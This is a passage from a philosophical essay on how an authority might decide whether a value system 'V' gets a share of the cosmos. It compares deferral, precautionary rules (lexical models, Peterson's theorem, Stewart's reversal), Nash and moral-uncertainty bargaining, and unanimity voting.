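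Deferral is a larger interference than excluding V. When the authority stopped V's holders, it could point to a 10% chance of something abhorrent. Deferral also stops X's holders, even if everyone agrees that they are harmless. On Benn's presumption of liberty, they can demand a justification. The authority might say that galaxies are finite, so an early claim by X takes something from people whose claims nobody has judged yet. That is a good answer if everyone owns the cosmos jointly or in equal shares. If nobody owns it, as Nozick assumed, X's holders can reply that they were free to go and nobody had the right to make them wait.

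Deferral would also have to be enforced before Forethought's guards could stop unlicensed ships, because the purpose of the wait is to decide how to build the guards. Until then, human governments would have to watch every factory capable of making a probe. Forethought says that people should not currently trust any government with surveillance this powerful, because an agency could use the same tools to find political dissidents. A government that could hold back every group on Earth would also be well placed to seize control, so measures to reduce d could increase it.

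Goldstein and Salib mainly object that the long reflection would have to block economic growth. Even at 3% a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, which would transform the society doing the reflecting. They argue that if the reflection is meant to prepare for radical change, somebody has to prevent that change in the meantime. They doubt that a liberal society could do this and wonder whether it would take bans on developing AI as well as on settling space.

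The objection is strongest against a reflection on everything at once. An authority that only wants to defer the allocation of galaxies could let the economy grow and prohibit only expeditions beyond the solar system to claim resources. Medicine, computing and nearly all other industry could carry on. Growth would make this ban harder to enforce, since richer groups can build ships more easily, but that isn't a reason to stop growth. The authority would still have to worry about the solar system's resources running out.

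### A wait that never ends

Elvis and Milligan considered how long the solar system's resources would last and proposed a "one-eighth principle", under which humanity would use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable material for as long as growth remains exponential. The other seven-eighths would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine. Even under this limit, the asteroid belt alone would provide over a million times as much iron as all the known ore reserves on Earth.

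Elvis and Milligan want a tripwire at the point where an economy has used one-eighth of its resources, because only three more doublings would use all of them and people, who are bad at judging exponential growth, tend not to notice a limit before that point. They rejected an earlier tripwire because a small error in the estimated growth rate would make the warning far too early or too late. If use grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles every 20 years, reaches one-eighth after 400 years and exhausts the solar system 60 years later.

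On those figures, an authority could allow ordinary growth and still defer every decision about other stars for about four centuries. That would largely answer Goldstein and Salib, since the economy would have doubled 20 times before anybody reached the tripwire. But if industry doubled every six months, those 20 doublings would take 10 years, so a deferral that permitted growth might last hardly longer than a single term of office. The last three doublings would take 18 months.

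Elvis and Milligan's case for setting the limit early also applies to galaxies. They think people will accept a restriction more easily in principle, while nobody has to give anything up, than later, when competing interests have developed and opportunities are running out. Their principle limits growth rather than preserving wilderness for ever, because it could lapse once growth was no longer exponential. It covers only the solar system and limits how much people use, whatever their values. An authority that applied it to 100 galaxies would release 12 and hold back 88, but would still have to decide whether V should get any of the 12.

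Permanent deferral would go much further and leave the whole cosmos as it is. Baum and Owe (2022) set out an argument for this in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. Some environmental ethicists find value in Earth's natural evolution, and a few extend this to the processes that form stars and planets, even where nothing lives. It might also be parochial to impose values from one planet on the rest of the cosmos. Baum and Owe accept that the cosmos should be left alone if it is already in its best form, but they doubt that it is. Hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, and from this they infer that it would be good to make dead planets more like Earth.

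That inference supports using some of the cosmos, but it doesn't show that every natural process should give way, since a person could value both living worlds and untouched ones. Baum and Owe propose preserving the Earth and its surroundings, possibly including the whole Milky Way, and transforming everything else into whatever has the most moral value. That would satisfy people who love the Earth as it is, but disappoint those who feel the same way about other galaxies. People who hold V would also still disagree with everyone else about what has the most moral value.

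A permanent reserve could come about without anyone choosing it. Each generation might have the same reasons to wait as the one before, since there would always be more to learn and the next century's loss of galaxies would always be tiny. People who wanted a permanent reserve would have a strong reason to insist that the reflection was unfinished, just as the holders of W and X would have a reason to keep failing V's holders in a test. The authority could prevent this by setting a date for the decision, but it would also have to say what happens if nobody agrees by then. V's holders would care a great deal whether the answer was a share for everyone, another century of waiting, or a free-for-all.

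## Precaution that compares options without a default

An authority whose deadline passes without agreement still has to do something about V. It could choose the option least likely to end in catastrophe, without treating any option as the default. This rule only compares options, so Sunstein's argument that precaution forbids everything doesn't apply to it.

### Forbidding and ranking

Let P(A) be the chance that option A ends in catastrophe, and let t be the most risk that a rule tolerates. Precaution could then take either of two forms:

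forbidding rule: reject every option A with P(A) > t

ranking rule: choose the option A with the lowest P(A)

The forbidding rule applies to each option separately, so it can reject all of them. If the authority must either include V or exclude it, and t is below 10%, the rule rejects both options. The ranking rule always permits at least one option, because in any list one option has the lowest risk or several tie for it. Unlike the strong principle that Sunstein attacked, the ranking rule rejects an option only when a safer one is available.

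A ranking rule doesn't require anyone to be the proponent, and it doesn't need exact probabilities as long as the authority can put the options in order. If the authority can't, because nobody knows whether V's holders are more likely to do something abhorrent or to protect something precious, the rule gives no guidance but remains consistent.

Another defence of forbidding rules is Per Sandin's suggestion that a precaution is always against some particular danger that people have in mind. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this suggestion in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even though heavy antibiotic use also helps resistant bacteria evolve. Steel objects that nobody has a good reason to leave the bacteria out of the decision. The same objection applies to V.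 A committee set up to prevent atrocities would call exclusion the precaution, and one set up to save endangered ways of life would call inclusion the precaution, but each would be ignoring the danger that concerns the other.

### Steel's two requirements

Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, which means that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. He thinks earlier writers left this too vague to answer the charge of incoherence, so he divides it into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution does not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

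Consistency works well when the two dangers are unequal. Suppose the chance of an abhorrent use were 10%, but the chance of losing something of great worth were only 4%. With t below 4%, the principle would recommend both excluding V and not excluding it, so that version is inconsistent. With t between 4% and 10%, it would recommend only exclusion. With t above 10%, it would recommend neither. In the original example both chances are 10%, so no value of t makes exclusion a consistent precaution. For the same reason, including V is not a consistent precaution against losing the thing of great worth.

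A milder measure can still pass. The fairly good guard considered earlier would bring the risk of inclusion down to 3%. With t at 5%, plain inclusion and plain exclusion both fail, but inclusion with a guard passes. An authority that regards inclusion as the risky step would add the guard, and one that regards exclusion as the risky step would replace it with guarded inclusion, so the starting point doesn't matter. This is about the best result that precaution achieves for V without a baseline, but it depends on somebody building the guard and on the choice of t. Nothing in the example justifies setting t at 5% rather than 2%, where guarded inclusion would fail too.

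### Sunstein's rule for catastrophes

Sunstein rejected strong precaution, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he proposed an anti-catastrophe principle for extremely serious dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators should identify the worst possible outcome of each approach and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of these, while still considering its costs. Two older rules also need no default. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, and minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best achievable result.

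The 10% figures for V are invented, and a real authority would have nothing so precise, so Sunstein's principle might well apply. The choice would then depend only on how bad each worst case is. Someone who thinks a galaxy of torture is worse than any loss would exclude V, but someone who thinks the loss could include the only correct view of ethics might include V. Deferral would do badly if its worst case is a tyrant taking everything during the wait, since that could mean both the torture and the loss.

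The anti-catastrophe principle replaces the question of which option is the default with the question of which disaster is worst. The second question is better because people can give reasons for an answer without first settling who owns the galaxies. But the principle leaves out likelihood, and an authority that knew one disaster was a thousand times more likely than the other would be foolish not to use that information.

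### Keeping precaution for ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, also confine precaution to extreme cases. They would let it decide only where there is a risk of ruin, a loss from which a system can't recover, as when a gambler loses everything or a species dies out. They leave other risks to ordinary cost–benefit analysis. They would severely limit genetically modified crops because their harm might spread across the planet, but they regard the dangers of nuclear energy as comparatively contained.

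Part of their argument is about repetition. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may seem worth taking once, but whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. The chance of ruin after n such risks is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which is about 63% after 10,000 of them and 99% after 50,000. The other part is about duration. If harm is the damage added up over all the time it lasts, then damage that lasts forever is infinite. Any chance of it, however small, outweighs every finite benefit.

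It isn't obvious which of V's two catastrophes counts as ruin. Taleb and colleagues reserve precaution for harm that spreads, so a distant galaxy full of torture might count as local harm if it never affected anyone outside it, and the authority could weigh it against benefits as it would a chemical spill. That can't be right as a moral judgement. Their definition suits ecosystems and banks, where the main question is whether one failure causes others. They also extend ruin to the complete destruction of "an irreplaceable aspect of a system", which seems to describe wrongful exclusion. Read literally, their rule might protect V's tradition more strongly than it protects V's victims.

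If both catastrophes count as infinite harms, including V and excluding it each have an expected harm of 10% of infinity. The expected harms would still be equal if one chance were 1% and the other 99%, so infinite harm can't guide a choice between two risks of ruin. Considering many value systems together doesn't help either. If 100 value systems each had V's odds, independently of one another, including them all would have a 99.997% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) of leading to at least one abhorrent use, and excluding them all would have the same chance of losing at least one thing of great worth.

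Taleb and colleagues would tell the authority to change its options so that ruin is no longer possible, which is good advice when it can be followed. They note that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years, so the risk from such variations can be treated as practically zero. No way of dividing up galaxies has a record like that, and neither does leaving them empty. The cosmos has been safely empty for a long time, but never while people nearby could build ships to fill it.

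If every option carries some risk of ruin, the obvious fallback is to choose the one with the smallest risk, which is again a rule that ranks the options.

### Catastrophe first, ordinary value second

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches formalized this idea in 2021 using a lexical ranking, in which a higher concern outweighs a lower one whatever the amounts. Alphabetical order works this way, since the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

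Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the rule before criticising it. Every outcome gets two numbers instead of one. The first, u₁, is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The authority then works out the expected value of each number for each option:

EU₁(A) = sum over all states s of P(s | A) × u₁(A, s)

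EU₂(A) = sum over all states s of P(s | A) × u₂(A, s)

Because u₁ is always −1 or 0, EU₁ is just the chance of catastrophe with a minus sign in front. The authority prefers B to A if

EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or

EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A)

Ordinary value therefore only breaks ties. If nothing counts as a catastrophe, u₁ is always 0, and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility theory, on which people should choose the option with the highest average value. As Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne explain, the lexical model gives up only one assumption of that theory, continuity. Continuity implies that if someone prefers a concert to an evening at home and an evening at home to death, there is some chance of death small enough that they would risk it for the concert. Most people take such a risk when they drive to the concert, but in the lexical model no chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept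 for a gain in ordinary value.

For V, suppose that harmless use of a share is worth 5, and set all other ordinary value aside.

| What V's holders would do | Chance | Include V (u₁, u₂) | Exclude V (u₁, u₂) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something abhorrent | 10% | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Protect something of great worth | 10% | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Nothing remarkable | 80% | (0, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Expected value | | (−0.1, 4) | (−0.1, 0) |

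The first numbers tie, so the authority compares the second, and inclusion wins 4 to 0. The rule gives this answer without treating any option as the default.

The answer depends on the zeros for exclusion, which are right only if V's share stays empty. If W would take the share and produce ordinary value of 6 with it, exclusion wins by 6 to 4. So the authority has to predict what would happen to the galaxy if V didn't get it. This is close to asking for a baseline, but the authority can predict what W will do without deciding whether W is entitled to do it.

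A tiny difference would also break the tie. If the chance of an abhorrent use were 10.1%, exclusion would win even if V's harmless use were worth a million times as much. With more options, ties become rarer still. Guarded inclusion, at 3%, would beat both of the others on the first number, so the second would not matter.

### Which catastrophe comes first

The example counts an abhorrent use and the loss of something of great worth as equally bad. Many people would disagree, and Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne extend the model so that one catastrophe can count as worse than another. They illustrate this with the rule that barred men who have sex with men from giving blood. They imagine three people who all consider infecting a patient and discriminating against donors to be catastrophes. Anna gives priority to avoiding infection, so she keeps the ban as long as there is any chance of one. Bob gives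 priority to avoiding discrimination, so he lifts it. Carmen thinks the two are comparable, so her decision depends on how likely an infection is and how bad she thinks discrimination is compared with infection.

The same three attitudes lead to different answers about V. Ranking one catastrophe above the other, with ordinary value last, requires a third number.

| Ranking | Include V | Exclude V | Choice |
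| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abhorrent use, then loss, then ordinary value | (−0.1, 0, 4) | (0, −0.1, 0) | Exclude |
| Loss, then abhorrent use, then ordinary value | (0, −0.1, 4) | (−0.1, 0, 0) | Include |
| Both catastrophes together, then ordinary value | (−0.1, 4) | (−0.1, 0) | Include |

The probabilities are the same in every row, and everyone follows the same lexical rule. They disagree only about which catastrophe matters more, and this dispute over ranking replaces the one over the baseline.

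Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne consider this an improvement. They don't say which ranking is right, and they accept that a model with so many adjustable parts can fit almost any decision. They think the model directs attention to better questions, namely whether two catastrophes are comparable and, if not, which one people should avoid first. They also think it can be misleading to describe such disputes as conflicts between precaution and a radically different principle. Only Anna applies the precautionary principle to the donors, but Bob's decision has the same formal structure as hers. In V's case, calling exclusion the cautious choice therefore doesn't show that its supporters have the right ranking.

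But the question of a default can return when someone chooses what to call a catastrophe, because that choice can depend on an unstated baseline. The model also allows someone to treat only one of the harms as a catastrophe and the other as an ordinary loss. A person who thinks of the cosmos as empty and unowned may see V never getting a share as merely a missed benefit, and would then count it as an ordinary loss and exclude V. A person who thinks V's holders were already entitled to a share would be more likely to count it as a catastrophe.

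Strict rankings also have consequences that few people would accept. If abhorrent use comes first, the authority must exclude V even when the chance of abhorrent use is one in a billion and the chance of losing something irreplaceable is 99%. The same reasoning would exclude W and X, because no value system is perfectly safe. If the loss comes first, the authority must include a group of avowed torturers for even a slim chance that they would also preserve a unique language. Carmen's approach avoids both results. If she thinks the loss is α times as bad as the abhorrent use, she includes V when α is above 1 and excludes it when α is below 1. Ordinary value decides only when α is exactly 1.

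If the catastrophes are treated as comparable, they can also be added up. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the lexical model to cases with several catastrophic risks. When the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the rule is to minimize the expected number. Of the three policies for 100 value systems considered earlier, this rule would choose exclusion on reasonable suspicion, because it led to the fewest catastrophes. That policy is not one of the two that people usually propose as defaults.

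### Where catastrophe begins

Stefánsson's main objection to the lexical model is about where to draw the line between a catastrophe and a merely bad outcome. He imagines a government that has drawn it at x extra intensive care patients and is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1 extra patients, and the economic benefit of staying open seems worth that. Then the least reliable expert in the country says the number might be x. Under the lexical model, no economic benefit can now justify staying open, even though the highest estimate has risen by only one patient.

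The line between acceptable and catastrophic outcomes could instead be vague, so that one more patient never crosses it. But then the government could keep accepting one more patient for a further economic gain until the hospitals were overwhelmed. That would certainly be a catastrophe, so the government would have to prefer the policy it started with, and it could cycle through the same policies again. It could prevent this by declaring that it may choose neither of two policies when it is unclear which is better. That would return it to the paralysis that Bartha and DesRoches meant to escape.

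This problem is serious for V because abhorrent uses come in degrees. An authority would have to decide how many suffering beings make a catastrophe, and enough ordinary wealth could then outweigh the suffering of one fewer. Human extinction has a clearer boundary, but Stefánsson points out that its probability raises a similar difficulty. In 2008 a few critics, among them the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right to dismiss them, but no judge could have been completely certain that they were wrong. If cancelling the collider carried no such risk, a lexical rule would have required cancelling it, however much physicists stood to learn.

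The authority could ignore risks below some tiny probability. It would then need to set an exact threshold, and one more critic could push an estimate just past it.

Bartha and DesRoches defend their model mainly as an accurate description of how precautionary reasoning works in real cases, but they also give a practical defence. When probabilities and values are too uncertain to calculate with, a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may produce better decisions than a precise calculation with made-up numbers. Stefánsson grants that this may often be true. This defence is less persuasive for V, because the rule still depends on which of two risks is larger, and it may be impossible to tell.

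### Peterson's proof

A different objection would apply even to an authority with perfect estimates. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for making decisions. He didn't mean, as Sunstein did, that it forbids every option. His version of the principle ranks them. He argued that the ranking conflicts with other things that a reasonable person should accept. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of his stronger theorem:

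- Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
- Archimedes: if a better non-fatal outcome becomes less likely relative to a worse one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it, and the reverse also holds.
- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, don't prefer the other.
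- Total order: any two options can be compared, and the preferences never run in a circle.

Peterson uses "fatal" to mean catastrophic, whether or not anyone dies. He proved that no one can satisfy all four conditions at once and concluded that precaution is the one to give up.

Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with a gamble that also shows where the conflict comes from. The gamble has four possible results, +10, +5, −5 and −10, each with a probability of 25%. A second gamble has the same results with probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The best and worst results are both less likely in the second gamble, and someone who thinks these changes balance will be indifferent between the two. But if −10 is a catastrophe and 25% is sufficiently more than 15%, precaution requires that person to prefer the second gamble, which contradicts their indifference.

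Boyer-Kassem doesn't dispute the logic, but he rejects Peterson's conclusion for three reasons. First, the proof assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution is often most useful when they can't. For example, the people who approved the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer didn't foresee that damage. Second, he argues that the Archimedean condition simply contradicts the view of those who favor precaution, that ordinary benefits can't make up for a risk of catastrophe. Third, Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option.

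The third point is easiest to see in Boyer-Kassem's example of a leaking nuclear plant, with figures added here for illustration. One way to repair the leak would kill the repair team in a single scenario, which has a 20% probability. Another would kill them in any of five scenarios, each with a 10% probability, for a total of 50%. Peterson's version compares 20% with 10% and recommends the second method. Any sensible version of precaution would recommend the first. The lexical model does, because it adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios that end in catastrophe.

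In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) answered that he could deal with each of these objections. Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that the theorem shows only where precaution differs from cost–benefit analysis. Someone who accepts precaution and rejects the Archimedean condition disagrees with Peterson but is still consistent.

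That seems right, and the lexical model is an example, since it openly rejects the condition. But later work has made the condition harder to reject. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) proves a similar conflict without dominance or total order, and allows for outcomes that nobody can compare. His theorem needs only one pair of options where the one with a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable. Suppose one plan for the cosmos has a 2% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance of a splendid future and an 88% chance of a tolerable one. Another has a 3% chance of catastrophe, a 90% chance of a splendid future and a 7% chance of a tolerable one. Anyone who would accept the second plan has to either say that 3% isn't sufficiently more than 2% or give up this form of precaution.

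Stefánsson (2018) shows in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that a version of precaution that ignores small differences in risk can lead to intransitive preferences when combined with a modest willingness to trade risk for benefit. A person could prefer a 3% risk to a 2% risk because of the added benefit, then 4% to 3%, and so on, but still refuse to go from 2% to 10%.

A version that ignores every risk below some threshold avoids this, but Stefánsson finds that it can't safely be used to judge policies one at a time. Suppose the authority ignores risks below 1%, and 100 value systems each have a 0.5% chance of doing something abhorrent. It could approve all 100 one by one without breaking its rule, but the chance of at least one abhorrent use would be 39%. To avoid that, it would have to consider every value system that will ever ask for a share before approving the first,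 which it can't do for groups that don't exist yet.

### Putting the comparison before the caution

Stewart suggests reversing the lexical order, so that the authority weighs costs and benefits first and applies caution second. In the first step, the authority uses a range of reasonable probabilities instead of a single figure, and keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one set of probabilities in the range. In the second step, it chooses the remaining option whose expected value is highest when the probabilities are least favourable to that option.

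This suits V, because nobody knows the real odds. Let p be the chance of an abhorrent use and q the chance that V's holders would protect something of great worth, and suppose each could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. On the scale used for deferral, an abhorrent use is worth −100, protecting the thing of great worth +100, harmless use 5 and exclusion 0. The expected values are then

include V: −100p + 100q + 5 × (1 − p − q)

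exclude V: 0

Each option is best for some values of p and q, so both pass the first stage. Including V could be worth as little as −6 (when p is 15% and q is 5%), while excluding it is never worth less than 0, so the authority should exclude V.

Now suppose the authority counts the thing of great worth as something the world stands to lose. Exclusion scores −100 when it destroys the thing, and inclusion scores 0 when it saves it:

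include V: −100p + 5 × (1 − p − q)

exclude V: −100q

For any p and q, the gap between the two options is the same as before, and both still pass the first stage. But at worst, including V is now worth −11.5 and excluding it −15, so the authority should include V. The probabilities haven't changed, nor have the judgements of how much better one outcome is than another. The only change is whether the authority describes saving the thing as a gain or failing to save it as a loss, and that depends on a baseline.

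## A default set by agreement

The authority's answer about V changed when it described a missed gain as a loss, and nothing about the galaxies shows which description is right. The parties could still agree on a baseline. Drivers in Britain keep left because everyone accepts the rule, though the left side is no more neutral than the right. A default for V might likewise be legitimate simply because the parties adopted it. But few drivers care which side they use, whereas the holders of W and V would care a great deal about the default, so they would have to bargain over it.

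### What happens if bargaining fails

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four conditions that the result of good-faith bargaining should meet. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list them:

- Changing the units in which a party measures its gains makes no difference.
- No available deal would be better for one party and at least as good for the others.
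- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Only one solution meets all four. If W and V are dividing 100 galaxies, it is the division that maximises

(w − d₁) × (v − d₂)

Here w and v are the galaxies that W and V receive. The disagreement point, d₁ and d₂, is what each would get if bargaining failed. If both sides value every galaxy equally, the answer is

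w = (100 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, and they split the rest equally. The two disagreement points below are the obvious candidates for the no-deal outcome. The second reuses the invented figures for a cosmos that stays unowned.

| If bargaining fails | W without a deal | V without a deal | W's share of the deal | V's share of the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
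| Everyone stays at home | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Anyone may take what they can reach | 50 | 2 | 74 | 26 |

V's holders get 24 more galaxies if failure to agree means that everyone stays at home. Nash's conditions don't favour either row, because they take the disagreement point as given. Which row applies to a real group is partly a question of fact. The first applies if the authority is strong enough to hold everyone back, and otherwise the second does.

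W's holders could do even better by making failure to agree worse for V's holders. Suppose they can credibly threaten something that V's holders dread as much as losing 40 galaxies. Then d₂ is −40, and V's holders settle for 5. Both sides would sign, since 5 is much better than −40 for V's holders, but hardly anyone would think that signing made the deal fair.

The solution also depends on how much each side wants additional galaxies. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, and W's holders value n galaxies at √n, they get about 33 and V's holders get about 67. W's holders then have a third of the territory but 58% of the value they would get from owning everything. V's holders can't gain by insisting that each galaxy is worth a million times what they said before, because the division stays the same under the first condition.

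### Bargaining between moral theories

The authority might also be unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as the parties to a bargain inside one decision-maker. They weight each theory by the decision-maker's confidence in it, which means choosing the option a that maximises the product, over all theories, of

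(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the value of option a under theory i, dᵢ is the value of the disagreement point under the same theory, and pᵢ is the decision-maker's confidence in that theory.

Suppose the authority is 60% confident in a theory that favours excluding V and 40% confident in one that favours including it. If the disagreement point is the worse of the two options for each theory, the solution is a lottery with a 60% chance of exclusion. If the authority could also compromise by including V with a guard, and this were 70% as good as the preferred option under each theory, the solution would be that compromise as long as the authority's confidence in each theory is between 30% and 70%.

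But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. They consider several disagreement points. One gives each theory its worst available result, as in the example. Another picks a theory at random, with probability proportional to confidence in it, and follows it. A third is "doing nothing", but an authority can't use this one if it doesn't know what would count as doing nothing.

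The choice of disagreement point can matter more than the authority's confidence in either theory. Suppose the authority is 99% sure of the theory that favours excluding V, and each theory puts the difference between including and excluding V at one unit. If the favoured theory rates a breakdown in bargaining as 200 units worse than including V, while the other theory rates it as no worse than excluding V, the bargaining solution is to include V. Any figure over 99 units would give the same result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling disagreement point and leave the choice open.

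They also found that the result depends on how many decisions go into one bargain. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, on which preventing extinction matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters most. If she treats the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she combines them, she should let the two die and give the money to preventing extinction, which satisfies the main priority of each theory. An authority that bargained over V alone could therefore reach a different answer from one that bargained over the whole cosmos.

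The 2019 version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favored a form of the standard method, which averages each option's score across theories, weighted by confidence in each theory. The published version leaves open whether that method or bargaining is better.

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a different disagreement point. They give each theory a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to their confidence in it. If bargaining fails, each share is spent as its theory recommends. In one case, Jane is equally confident in a theory on which it is better for more people to be born and a theory on which it is better for fewer to be. Without a bargain, half her money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Spending everything on malaria nets is better than this according to both theories, so that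 is the bargaining solution. Groups that wanted to fill the galaxies and groups that wanted them empty might find similar compromises.

This method produces a definite default because it assigns property before bargaining begins. An authority with 10% confidence in V's values would give V 10 of the 100 galaxies to start with. Real groups would first have to settle who owns the cosmos in the absence of an agreement, and whether to divide it by counting people or views.

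### Why unanimity favours whatever already stands

The parties could vote instead. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists Buchanan and Tullock argued that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, rational people would want every collective decision to require everyone's consent. A majority can make decisions that harm a minority, and anybody might end up in the minority. If everyone has a veto, nobody has to accept a decision that leaves them worse off.

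Their example is a factory whose smoke harms the people living nearby. If the harm is real, they argued, some scheme will suit everyone, such as taxing the residents to compensate the firm for installing cleaner equipment. If no such scheme exists, the harm is "only apparent and not real". The residents pay because the factory is already emitting smoke. If the firm had needed the residents' consent to build the factory, it would have had to pay them.

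The equivalent question for V is whether its holders may leave by default. If they may, anyone who fears them has to compensate them for staying. Otherwise, V's holders have to compensate everyone who fears them before they can leave. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of unanimity that fit these cases. Under one, any group whose members all agree may go ahead, so V's holders may leave. Under the other, nobody may act until the whole community agrees, so they must stay until everyone consents. A commitment to unanimity therefore doesn't determine the default.

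Unanimity protects an existing default. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, separate two complaints about this. One is that the rule treats options unequally. If five people vote under a two-thirds rule, a change needs four votes, so the old arrangement stays whether two or three of them want the change. Under unanimity, a single opponent can keep it in place. The other complaint is that the rule treats people unequally, because those who like the old arrangement can impose it on everyone else.

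A contributor to a discussion in Liberty Matters (2013) replies that Buchanan gave the status quo "absolutely no normative weight" and only started his analysis from it. That may be a fair reading of Buchanan, but the status quo still stays in place whenever anyone objects to changing it.

The political scientist Douglas Rae thought unanimity was unattractive because it could let someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat while another person's sick child went hungry. He also argued that universal consent is impossible. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), he emphasised that government inaction is also a policy choice. If W's holders insist on leaving and X's holders insist that everybody stay, one group must live with an outcome it rejected.

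In *Political Argument* (1965), Brian Barry raised another objection to the veto, that people can use it to extort concessions. A sect with no interest in space could demand 20 galaxies in exchange for signing.

Buchanan and Tullock knew that reaching unanimity would be slow and difficult. They expected people to agree unanimously on a less demanding rule for everyday decisions, because over a long series of votes nobody could predict how often they would lose. This argument is weaker for allocating galaxies, because there may be only one allocation and V's holders already know they are a minority.

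Majority rule might still protect them better than a higher threshold would. McGann (2002), in *The tyranny of the super majority*, gives an example with eight voters, which fits a council where W and X have three delegates each and V has two. If a decision needs five votes, any two groups can make it, so V is as useful a partner as W or X. If it needs six, W and X can decide together, and V has no influence. If it needs seven, every group has a veto, and the status quo is very hard to change.

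McGann thinks majority rule protects minorities because majorities are unstable. A group left out of a coalition can offer some of the coalition's members a better deal and form a new one with them. But this protection ends once the allocation becomes permanent. If W and X divide the galaxies between them and their ships leave, V's delegates have nothing left to offer.

### Precaution as a political principle

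A community could also vote on what precaution should mean. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) accept that it isn't always rational to put safety before gains, but they think it is always wrong to impose a risk on people who haven't consented to it. For example, they think it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone else's head, however unlikely the gun is to fire, and even with a water pistol.

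Yet every country that permits cars puts pedestrians at risk for faster and cheaper transport. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar therefore treat precaution as a political principle, which requires a community to reconcile the duty not to impose risks with its other aims. Communities can reasonably do this in different ways. A country in a famine, for instance, may care more about growing enough food than about strict safety rules.

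They recommend that each community debate and adopt a standard form of argument for precaution. Their own version tests a practice against five premises:

1. The practice is meant to produce some benefit, and it can.
2. It is scientifically plausible that the practice would cause some harm.
3. The harm is significant.
4. There is no morally acceptable situation in which the potential victims, knowing the facts, would consent to the risk.
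5. If the harm happened, the benefit would not make up for it.

If all five are true, the community should use a safer alternative. If there isn't one, it should reduce the harm. If that is impossible too, it should ban the practice until new evidence justifies reconsidering the ban.

When applied to including V, the argument leads to a guard if one is available and to a ban if it isn't. But excluding V is also a practice, so someone could apply the same test to it. The result then depends mostly on the fifth premise. If a community thinks that nothing V might protect could make up for a galaxy of torture, but that preventing the torture would make up for losing what V might protect, the test rules out only inclusion. If it thinks that neither could make up for the other, the test can rule out both inclusion and exclusion. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar argue that their form of argument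 can't produce contradictory conclusions. Two bans wouldn't contradict each other, but they would leave an authority that had to choose between including and excluding V with no permitted option.

Their approach is more helpful with the burden of proof. In 2001 Ireland asked an international tribunal to act against British nuclear plants that would release waste into the Irish Sea. The tribunal found too little proof of serious harm, but two judges thought that precaution required Britain to prove the releases safe. Under the five premises, both countries would have given evidence on whether there was a scientifically plausible way for the waste to cause harm, and neither would have had to prove how likely that harm was. By the same standard, V's opponents could not rely on distaste for its holders' beliefs and would need a credible account of how those holders might come to do something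 abhorrent.

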